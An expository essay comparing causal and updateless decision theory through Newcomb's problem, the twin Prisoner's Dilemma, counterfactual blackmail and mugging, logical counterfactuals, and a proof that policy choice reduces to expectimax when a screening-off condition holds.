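# Causal and updateless decision theory, and whether a causal agent would keep its own decision rule

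## The two theories and what it means for a decision rule to be stable

Causal decision theory (CDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two rules for how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. They agree about most ordinary choices, but disagree when something in the agent's surroundings responds to how the agent decides as well as to what it does. Examples include a predictor who has studied the agent and an exact copy of the agent. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, and their debate led to the question of whether an agent would keep its own decision rule. Choosing a rule is itself a decision, so an agent can use its current rule to judge whether it would do better with another one. A CDT agent sometimes concludes that it would.

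### Expected utility and causal intervention

An *act* is an option the agent has at a given moment. An *observation* is anything the agent learns, and the agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations so far. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, which is higher for outcomes the agent wants more. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability.

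The probabilities used to weight outcomes must be chosen with care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on a similar case. The student passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing after studying has utility 1, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5 and failing without studying −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

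So the probabilities must depend on the act, and the quarrel is about which kind of dependence should count. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the common core of the competing theories roughly like this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a after the history x. CDT differs from its older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), in how it interprets the hooked arrow. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of o given that the agent does a, while CDT considers what a would bring about.

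The difference matters in a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a single gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. The textbook chapter assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 for people who smoke and 0.2 for people who don't. An evidential agent uses these conditional probabilities to value smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it gives up smoking, even though it is certain that smoking does it no harm.

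CDT avoids this by changing how the agent imagines its options. The most explicit version uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, the agent finds the node for its own act and cuts every arrow that leads into it. It then sets the node to the act under consideration and follows the arrows that lead out, recomputing whatever lies downstream. Every other variable keeps the probability it already had. Pearl writes this operation, a *causal intervention*, as do(ACT = a), and with it Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT in one line:

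CDT(x) = the act a that maximises E[ V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ]

Here E is expectation, V is the utility the agent ends up with, and OBS = x records its history. A CDT agent thus conditions on its observations first and then compares interventions. In the gene story, intervening on smoking removes the arrow from the gene to smoking, so cancer has the same probability q whichever act the agent considers. Smoking has expected utility 1 − 10q and abstaining has −10q, so the agent smokes.

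There are other ways to write the theory. The philosopher David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on what:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K & A)

Each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on its present acts. The agent's choice does not change the probability of any K, which has the same effect as Pearl's cut. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the various versions make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object to the graph version because nobody has explained in general how to draw a graph in which "the agent's act" is a single node, when the agent is a mass of transistors or neurons, perhaps spread over several machines. The objection doesn't affect the textbook problems, because somebody has already drawn the graph for them.

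### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record, right 99% of the time in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, has already predicted the agent's choice. Before leaving, she put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left the box empty if she expected two-boxing.

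| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000. In the causal graph, no arrow runs from the act to the contents of the box, so p is the same under both interventions. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so the agent almost always finds the opaque box empty.

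With conditional probabilities, the result is reversed. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000, and two-boxing has one of $11,000. At these stakes, this calculation favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

CDT has a good argument for two-boxing. Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it gives a better result in each possible state of the world. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She signals "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know in advance what she would signal, so you can follow her advice even if you have no such friend.

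One-boxers answer that they end up richer. The chapter's two-boxer replies that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying a business-class ticket. On this view, the one-boxers had better options. They chose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and took the smaller sum, while the two-boxers chose between $1,000 and nothing and took the $1,000.

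Causal decision theorists can accept that it is better to be a one-boxer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a position on which a rational person who expects to face the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition causes the favourable prediction, but one-boxing would still be irrational once the boxes are in place. This position is coherent, but it means that CDT recommends two-boxing while also recommending being the kind of agent who one-boxes. After more than fifty years, philosophers have reached no consensus on the problem. The dispute is over whether the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed while it compares its options. If it should, the dominance argument is valid.

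### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The same structure appears without any predictor. Two players each choose, once and without communicating, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In another version of the game, the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is identical. Neither player's act causes the other's, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability p to its copy cooperating whether it cooperates or defects itself. It expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by one unit whatever p is. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

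The CDT agent's calculation gives weight to a case in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which is impossible for two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input. The two acts have a *logical dependence*, meaning that they must match because the same algorithm produces both. An intervention on one player's physical act breaks this dependence. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem with the twin's act in place of the contents of the box. Problems are called *Newcomblike* when something that matters depends on how the agent decides but is not caused by the agent's act.

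Exact copies are rare, but the conflict also arises without them. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches your choice only 90% of the time. At that rate, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2, and with these payoffs cooperators do better on average whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. Defenders of CDT accept those averages but still defect, for the same reason two-boxers give: their choice can't affect the other player's, and defecting earns one more unit whichever choice the other player makes.

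### From acts to policies

In both problems the agent chooses once and learns nothing new beforehand. Most agents observe and act repeatedly, so we can evaluate either their single acts or their whole policies. A *policy* assigns an act to every history of observations the agent might have, including histories that never occur. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of histories, and with two acts available after each of ten possible histories there are already 1,024.

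An agent using updateless decision theory chooses the policy with the highest value under the beliefs it held before it observed anything, counting everything that depends on the policy. It then follows that policy whatever it observes. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced the idea before it had its current name.

### Dynamic consistency, reflective stability and self-recommendation

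Writers on these theories often say that CDT is "unstable", and they can mean different things by it.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if a plan it judged best earlier still seems best to it when the time comes to carry it out. A CDT agent is not dynamically consistent in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. The agent is dying in a desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Suppose that she is equally accurate with honest and dishonest passengers, and that the agent could commit to a plan in the desert. Planning to pay has an expected cost of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for planning not to pay. CDT therefore favours committing to pay, because the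 plan affects whether the driver takes the agent. Once the agent is in the city, though, paying costs $1,000 and brings about nothing it wants, so a CDT agent keeps the money. An agent that can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave it in the desert.

The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes temporal inconsistency as having conflicting desires over time, and gives the familiar example of people who discount the near future too steeply and so repeatedly snooze their alarms. The hitchhiker is a more unusual case, because it wants the same things in the city as in the desert and only what its actions can affect has changed.

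An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor has a *reflectively stable* decision rule if, judging by that rule, it expects no gain from replacing it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* uses a stricter test, which requires that the agent *only* build successors that think as it does in the respect at issue. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will build only machines with the same goal, because any other kind would make fewer paperclips, so its goal is stable. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough, will build another satisficer. But it may also build a maximiser if it expects the results to be good enough, so it fails the stricter test even though it has nothing to gain from the change.

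The third notion, *self-recommendation*, requires no power to change anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) made it precise. A complete strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. Given an agent's beliefs and utilities, a decision rule is self-recommending from that agent's perspective when the complete strategies that followers of the rule might carry out are among those the rule ranks best out of all possible strategies.

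Meacham's example of failure is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she leaves Eden and loses 10 units of value. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so on causal reasoning she gains by accepting each one. She therefore accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. By CDT's own ranking, taking the first hundred pieces and stopping is far better than what a CDT agent does. A defender of CDT could blame the infinity of choices, but the hitchhiker case involves only a single payment and shows a similar gap between what a CDT agent would plan and what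 it does.

Meacham does not expect any rule to recommend itself from every perspective. Suppose an agent knows how a coin landed, but also knows she will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She would prefer always betting on the right side to following her rule with worse information. An agent who expects to stop caring about happiness and start caring only about money has a similar reason to distrust her later choices. Because neither case shows a defect in the rule, Meacham considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep their utilities and stick to the rule. Even for these agents, CDT can fail to recommend itself.

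A decision rule is stable or unstable only relative to what the agent believes about its environment. Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. If it believes that the predictor will examine it tonight, it expects to gain by turning itself into a one-boxer this afternoon, because the change would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. If it believes that she made her prediction last week, it keeps its rule, because the change would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. Its current rule, its preferences and the possible payoffs are the same in both cases. If the agent instead believes that nothing around it is correlated with its acts except through their effects, CDT and its rivals agree on the value of every act, as Yudkowsky and Soares show for the theories they compare, and the agent has no Newcomblike problem to prepare for.

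A claim that CDT is unstable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a set of beliefs. The comparison with UDT needs the same care. We need to ask whether, and how, choosing a whole policy ever gives a different result from choosing each act as it comes, and under which assumptions the difference disappears. Where the difference remains, we also need to ask what a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would become.

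## How a policy can matter beyond the actions it produces

A policy's most obvious effect is the acts it produces. If that were its only effect, an agent would have little reason to choose a whole policy in advance, and under suitable assumptions choosing acts one at a time provably gives the same result. But in Newcomb's problem and in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, a policy also matters in ways that don't pass through the agent's acts.

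### Routes from a policy to an outcome

A policy can affect an outcome through someone who reads, predicts or simulates it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver responds to the passenger's plan before the passenger can carry it out. The Alignment Forum post *UDT1.01* describes a bank with a brain scanner that lends only to people who would repay. It distinguishes such cases, where somebody responds to what the agent will do, from cases where somebody responds to what it *would* do in a situation that may never arise. An example of the second kind is a party game in which the players try to find a werewolf among them. A player who answers questions about his role only when he is innocent gives himself away by staying silent when he is the werewolf, so a careful player refuses to answer in every game. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes the problems such theories are meant for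 as those in which the agent's payoff may depend on how it would behave given any input, including inputs it never receives.

A policy can also matter through other systems that run the same algorithm, such as the agent's copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a good predictor similarly, because her model of the agent works out the same answer as the agent. They compare the agent and this model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work out 6288 + 1048 and one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. The gene in the smoking story, by contrast, correlates with smoking but doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so supposing that the agent decides otherwise gives no reason to suppose a different gene.

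When a CDT agent compares acts, it treats the predictor's judgement as fixed. If it were choosing a policy before she examined it, it would consider the effect on her prediction, because changing the policy causally affects what a later reader finds. It would still not consider any effect on a copy in another room, because rewriting one program doesn't change the other. UDT considers the effects of the agent's acts, the responses of people who read its policy, and the behaviour of its copies.

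### UDT as a procedure

UDT starts from a prior, which is the agent's probability distribution over possible worlds before it has observed anything. It gives each policy π the value

V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of how w would go if the agent's policy were π. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest value, called the *ex ante optimal policy*. When it later has the history x, it performs the act π*(x).

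In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai represents each possible world as a computer program that may call the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps many times. To work out the consequences of an output, the agent substitutes it wherever the program calls the algorithm and traces the rest of the run. A program may also contain a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as the algorithm, and the agent has to account for that too.

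The agent first chooses a policy, which is a map from histories to acts, and then uses its observations only to look up which act to take. It never discards the worlds that its observations rule out. It can still respond to evidence, because a good policy assigns different acts to different histories. Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red and is scored on its accuracy. The best policy states 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, just as an agent that updated its beliefs would.

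Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, did not choose the whole map at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the difference. On receiving an input X, a UDT 1.0 agent looks for the best output Y for that input alone:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete account of how all the world-programs run, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. M therefore combines the agent's uncertainty about the world with its judgement of what its output would entail. UDT 1.1 evaluates an entire map f from inputs to outputs:

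EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

It finds the best map before looking at its input and then returns the output that the map assigns to that input.

The change matters when the best act in one situation depends on what the agent does in another. Suppose two copies of an agent are in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each can see its room number and press button A or B, and they win $10 if they press different buttons. Under UDT 1.0, the copy in room 1 may have no idea what its algorithm returns in room 2. It then values both buttons at $5 and breaks the tie by some rule, such as alphabetical order. The other copy does the same, so both press A and win nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible maps from rooms to buttons and finds that "A in room 1, B in room 2" is worth $10. The reverse map is worth the same, but both copies break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same map. UDT 1.0 could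 also win here with a well-informed M, but nothing in the procedure guarantees one. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would also give the best map, until he found an apparent counterexample, as he explains in a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01*.

The post explains the failure using game theory. The agent in its various situations is like a group of players who all want the same thing. Such a group can settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own move, even though everyone would be better off if several changed together.

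Optimising the whole map takes a lot of computation. In an episode of ten steps, with two possible observations and two possible acts at each step, the agent has 1,023 partial histories to plan for and about 10³⁰⁸ policies to compare. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy, some environment rewards only that policy and punishes all others. This is possible in the post's environments because the probability of each new observation can depend on the agent's entire policy, including the acts it assigns to histories that never occur.

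### Choosing before updating

UDT differs from CDT in two ways. It chooses a policy before updating on any observation, and it counts logical dependence as well as causal dependence. An agent could adopt either change without the other. An agent that follows *updateless CDT* adopts only the first. It chooses a whole policy under its prior, but counts only what that choice would cause.

Soares and Fallenstein show the effect of timing in a problem they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can perfectly predict its behavior. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once she releases it, the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million within a day. She dislikes risk, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure the agent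 will pay.

Suppose the researcher has already released the virus. Paying costs $100 million, refusing costs at least $150 million, and nothing the agent does now can undo the release, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this, so she releases the virus and collects the money.

An updateless CDT agent compares the policies "pay if blackmailed" and "refuse if blackmailed". The researcher reads the agent's code before she acts, so the policy causes her decision. She releases the virus if the agent would pay, in which case the agent loses $100 million, but if the agent would refuse, she doesn't release it and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and would stick to it even if the virus somehow appeared.

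The result doesn't depend on perfect prediction. Suppose the researcher always blackmails agents that would pay and mistakenly blackmails a fraction e of those that would refuse, causing each of these exactly $150 million in damage. Refusing then has an expected cost of $150e million, which is less than the $100 million cost of paying whenever e is below two thirds.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that selects policies can always select the policy of acting as if it had updated on everything it saw. So if it has the same prior as an agent that updates first, and the two agree about what each policy would lead to, it does at least as well in expectation. It can do better when the updating agent cannot imitate the best policy.

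### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the distinction between the two changes precise. In its graphs, each ordinary variable has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision, D, is the agent's decision rule, R. When the agent makes only one decision, the rule is the same as the policy.

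In Newcomb's problem, one path runs from R to D and on to the payoff. Another runs from R through the predictor's method to her prediction, and from there to the payoff. CDT and updateless CDT intervene at different points:

CDT: E[ U | do(D = d), OBS = x ]

Updateless CDT: E[ U | do(R = r) ]

An intervention on the decision D cuts the arrow from the rule R, so the choice does not affect the prediction and the CDT agent takes both boxes. An intervention on R leaves its paths to both the decision and the prediction intact. Choosing a one-boxing rule therefore makes it likely that the predictor fills the opaque box, so the updateless CDT agent one-boxes. This result holds only if the predictor examined the rule the agent is choosing. If a blackmailer relies on an older copy of the agent's code, as in retro blackmail, the updateless CDT agent still pays.

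Unlike CDT, updateless CDT intervenes on the rule instead of the act and does not condition on what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent must make both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act. Their example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing the million*. If she is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million, and otherwise takes the $1,000, expects $990,010.

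Suppose the agent sees the million and then chooses a rule, conditioning on what it sees. The contents of the box are now fixed, so the rule can affect the payoff only through the act it produces. A rule of taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and a rule of taking one gives $1,000,000, so the agent takes both, as a CDT agent would. Choosing a policy achieves nothing here because the agent has already stopped considering the worlds in which the policy would have made a difference. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, defends taking both boxes in this problem as rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

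MacDermott and colleagues add that, for an agent that conditions on its observations, it is hard to construct a reasonable problem where choosing a rule differs from choosing an act. That seems too strong, since the ordinary Newcomb's problem is such a problem. The agent there has no relevant observation to condition on, and by their own formulas it one-boxes if it intervenes on its rule but two-boxes if it intervenes on its act. Their claim does hold when the observation reveals the prediction.

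The wording of the transparent problem also avoids a contradiction. If the predictor had to foresee whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make every prediction false by following the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". The prediction and the act would then depend on each other, so the graph would contain a cycle. There is no cycle if the prediction depends on the agent's rule, for example on what it prescribes for one particular observation.

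The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference between causal and logical dependence. Both players' programs come from the same source code. A physical change to one player's policy would alter only the compiled program on that player's machine. A logical change would make the source code compile differently everywhere, which would change the twin's policy too. An updateless CDT agent considers the physical change, so it defects. An agent that considers the logical change compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

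| | Causal dependence only | Logical dependence as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses an act after updating | CDT: takes both boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, pays the blackmailer, defects against a twin | Updateful functional decision theory: one-boxes in the ordinary version, takes both transparent boxes, pays the blackmailer, cooperates with a twin |
| Chooses a policy before updating | Updateless CDT: one-boxes in both versions, refuses the blackmailer, defects against a twin | UDT: one-boxes in both versions, refuses the blackmailer, cooperates with a twin |

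MacDermott and colleagues give the verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the twin. The blackmail verdicts in the right-hand column follow from the reasoning about transparent boxes, because an agent that takes the release of the virus as given also holds the researcher's prediction fixed. MacDermott and colleagues call the theory at the bottom right functional decision theory, after Yudkowsky and Soares, who ask which output of the agent's decision function would have the best results. MacDermott's group thinks that Dai's UDT relies on the same kind of dependence, although neither theory has a formal definition that would settle the comparison.

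### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that refuses to be blackmailed by a good predictor never suffers for its policy, because the virus never arrives. Counterfactual mugging is a harder test of updatelessness, because the agent has to give up money and gets nothing back. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest and reliable predictor called Omega that tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

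Under the agent's prior, heads and tails each have probability 1/2. A policy of paying on tails is worth

½ · (−$100) + ½ · $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. Omega only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If it predicts the agent's choice correctly with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r) dollars, so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

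A CDT agent refuses to pay when Omega asks, although it would have agreed to the arrangement before the toss. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the same is true of an evidential agent, because it already knows that the coin landed tails and so its payment can't be good news about the coin. An updateless CDT agent pays, provided Omega examines a policy already in place. Whether an agent pays therefore depends mainly on whether it updates before it chooses.

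The objection to paying is that the agent knows it will lose $100 and gain nothing. Nesov states this objection forcefully himself and rules out the easy reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The coin may even be deterministic, landing tails in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe, so that almost nobody elsewhere collects the $10,000. These conditions matter because people's intuitions often depend on repetition. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the problem reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers.

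One commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar comparison. Only two lottery tickets remain, and one of them will win $10,000. While you are out, a friend buys one on your behalf for $100. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. Many people would pay him. Another commenter objects that you have reasons to pay a friend that don't apply to Omega, since you have a continuing relationship with him and want to encourage such favours.

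The usual reply is to imagine that the coin had landed heads. In that case, Omega tells the agent that it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the agent hadn't refused to pay. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays, and it can be that kind only if it pays when the coin lands tails. An objector can answer that the coin has already landed, and that paying now doesn't increase anyone's chance of receiving $10,000.

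A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents that pay end up $9,900 richer for certain, and agents that refuse get nothing. But this version doesn't isolate updatelessness, because an agent that updates but recognises logical dependence can also decide to pay, reasoning that it would respond to heads and tails in the same way. An agent can't reason this way in Nesov's version, where Omega asks for money only if the coin lands on one particular side.

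The answer also depends on the agent's prior. Another commenter imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent believes, before meeting either, that it will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Agents with different priors can therefore disagree about whether to pay, even when they face the same Omega and know how the coin landed.

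*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents such recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, to make them less counterintuitive. This consideration is separate from decision theory but leads to the same choices. On this reading, the objector is right about the cost of the act, and the agent pays because its earlier self would have agreed to. Both sides' figures are correct, since the policy is worth $4,950 while heads is still possible and the act costs $100 once the agent knows that the coin landed tails. A defender of UDT still has to accept that following the ex ante optimal policy can mean knowingly taking a loss.

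### The problem of logical counterfactuals

To use UDT, an agent needs to know what would happen in each world under each policy. If the agent is a deterministic program, it implements only one of those policies, and supposing that it implements another contradicts a mathematical fact. If a program returns "refuse" on a certain input, asking what would happen if it returned "pay" on that input is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. CDT uses causal intervention to handle false suppositions about physical acts, but there is no accepted rule for which mathematical facts to keep when supposing that another is false.

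Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for the consequences of its outputs, and he named reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. McAllister's function M has the same role, and the formalism doesn't specify how to calculate it.

Soares and Fallenstein examine two attempts to fill the gap. One adds logical connections and a node for the agent's algorithm to a causal graph, then evaluates a policy by changing that node. This requires finding every instance of the algorithm in the world, even if another programmer wrote it in a different language or disguised it. The graph would also need to represent partial dependence, such as an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or one that relies on a rough model of the agent.

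The other attempt uses formal proofs. Let A() be the agent's algorithm and E() a program that computes the outcome. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each policy π, it searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that if A() = π, then E() is that outcome, and it returns the first policy for which it finds one. In a blackmail problem with a perfect predictor, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, but none that paying does, because the blackmailer's copy of A() would also refuse and she would leave the agent alone. The procedure therefore returns "refuse" without anyone specifying where the copies are.

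A procedure that picks a policy by proving what outcome each one leads to can go wrong when it can also prove that the program doesn't return a given policy. Suppose a program always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return Med. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, so one can also prove that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may then pick Med as the best policy, although its outcome is worth only 2.

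The error can't arise in this form when the procedure evaluates itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and it would choose one such policy, contradicting the proof. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. This argument applies only to self-evaluation. It doesn't explain what would happen if some other program returned a different output, or how to handle uncertain environments, where proofs about a single outcome are usually unavailable. An agent could try conditioning on A() = π instead, but conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. *On Functional Decision Theory* raises the same difficulty against Yudkowsky and Soares, who also need probabilities for what would happen if their theory recommended an act that it doesn't recommend.

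The gap affects only one of UDT's two changes to CDT, the use of logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that experimenters could in principle learn what a CDT agent needs to know by finding similar agents in the same situation and assigning them acts at random. For updateless CDT, they could assign decision rules at random, as long as the predictor didn't foresee the assignment. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal what follows from a logical intervention. As a substitute, MacDermott and colleagues suggest an updateless form of evidential decision theory, which chooses a policy by ordinary conditional probabilities. In their view, it seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking case.

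## When a policy fixed at the start of an episode is just causal decision theory

An agent can choose each act when the time comes, taking into account what it expects to choose later, or it can settle on a whole policy before it observes anything. In many problems both methods lead to the same acts, because the policy affects the world only through the acts it actually produces. This assumption is called the *screening-off condition*, and when it holds, an agent that fixes its policy at the start is an ordinary CDT agent. Chess boards and slot machines satisfy the condition. A blackmailer who reads the agent's source code violates it, because the blackmailer can respond to the policy itself.

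### Two ways to compute a plan

In an episode with a fixed number of steps, the agent performs an act a at each step and then makes an observation e. Here the agent's history h includes its own acts, and hae is the history that results from adding a and e to h. Each complete history h has a utility U(h).

The agent doesn't know which world w it is in, but it has a prior P(w). Under the screening-off condition, the probability of w doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The probability of the next observation may depend on the world, the history and the act, but not on what the policy prescribes for other histories. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule therefore predicts its next observation like this, with the sum running over the possible worlds:

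P(e | h, a) = Σ P(w | h) · P(e | w, h, a)

The agent's past acts are not evidence about w, although the observations that followed them are. So P(e | h, a) is also the probability of e under the causal intervention do(a).

*Expectimax* alternates between maximising over the agent's acts and averaging over the world's responses. Let B(h) be the best expected utility that the agent can get from h onwards, and Q(h, a) the expected utility of doing a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

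B(h) = U(h) if h is complete

Q(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) · B(hae)

B(h) = the maximum of Q(h, a) over all acts a

The calculation starts at the end of the episode. The agent finds the best last act for each history it might have by then, uses the values of those acts to find the best act one step earlier, and continues back to the beginning. An agent that takes the act with the highest Q at every history is applying CDT one step at a time and correctly expects to keep applying it.

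The other method gives each policy π a single value in advance:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

This sum runs over complete histories, and P(h | π) is the prior probability of history h if the agent's policy is π. The sum is the ex ante value from the definition of UDT, with the possible outcomes grouped by history.

### Why the two methods agree

The proof begins by breaking P(h | π) into single steps. If h contains an act that π wouldn't have chosen, its probability is zero. Otherwise it is the product of the agent's predictions along the way:

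P(h | π) = P(e₁ | a₁) · P(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) · P(e₃ | a₁e₁a₂e₂, a₃) · …

Each factor involves only acts that the agent performs in h, because the screening-off condition rules out any other influence of π. The product is correct because Bayes' rule makes each prediction equal to the prior probability of all the observations so far, including the new one, divided by the prior probability of the earlier ones. Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving the prior probability of the whole sequence.

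Now let V(π | h) be the expected utility of following π from h onwards. The product form means that the agent can calculate it one step at a time:

V(π | h) = Σ P(e | h, π(h)) · V(π | hπ(h)e)

No policy π does better than expectimax from any history h, meaning that V(π | h) is at most B(h). This is true of complete histories, where both equal U(h). Suppose it is also true of every history one step longer than h. Then replacing V with B on the right-hand side can't lower the sum. The new sum is Q(h, π(h)), which is at most B(h) because B(h) is the maximum of Q(h, a) over actions a. So the claim holds for h too, and repeating the argument extends it back to the start of the episode. An agent that follows expectimax reaches the maximum at every step, so its policy is ex ante optimal.

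Conversely, an ex ante optimal policy never prescribes an act that expectimax would reject at a history it reaches with positive probability. Suppose it did so at a history h, reached with probability p. Changing the policy to follow expectimax from h onwards would raise its value by at least p times the difference between B(h) and the Q of the rejected act. The change would lose nothing elsewhere, since the probabilities of other histories don't depend on what the agent would do at h. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

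So apart from ties, both methods pick the same acts at every history that the agent reaches with positive probability. They can differ at histories the agent never reaches. For example, a policy that declines a bet can prescribe any act for the case where the agent has accepted it, without lowering the policy's ex ante value. Expectimax prescribes an act that maximizes expected value even in that case.

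### What each assumption does

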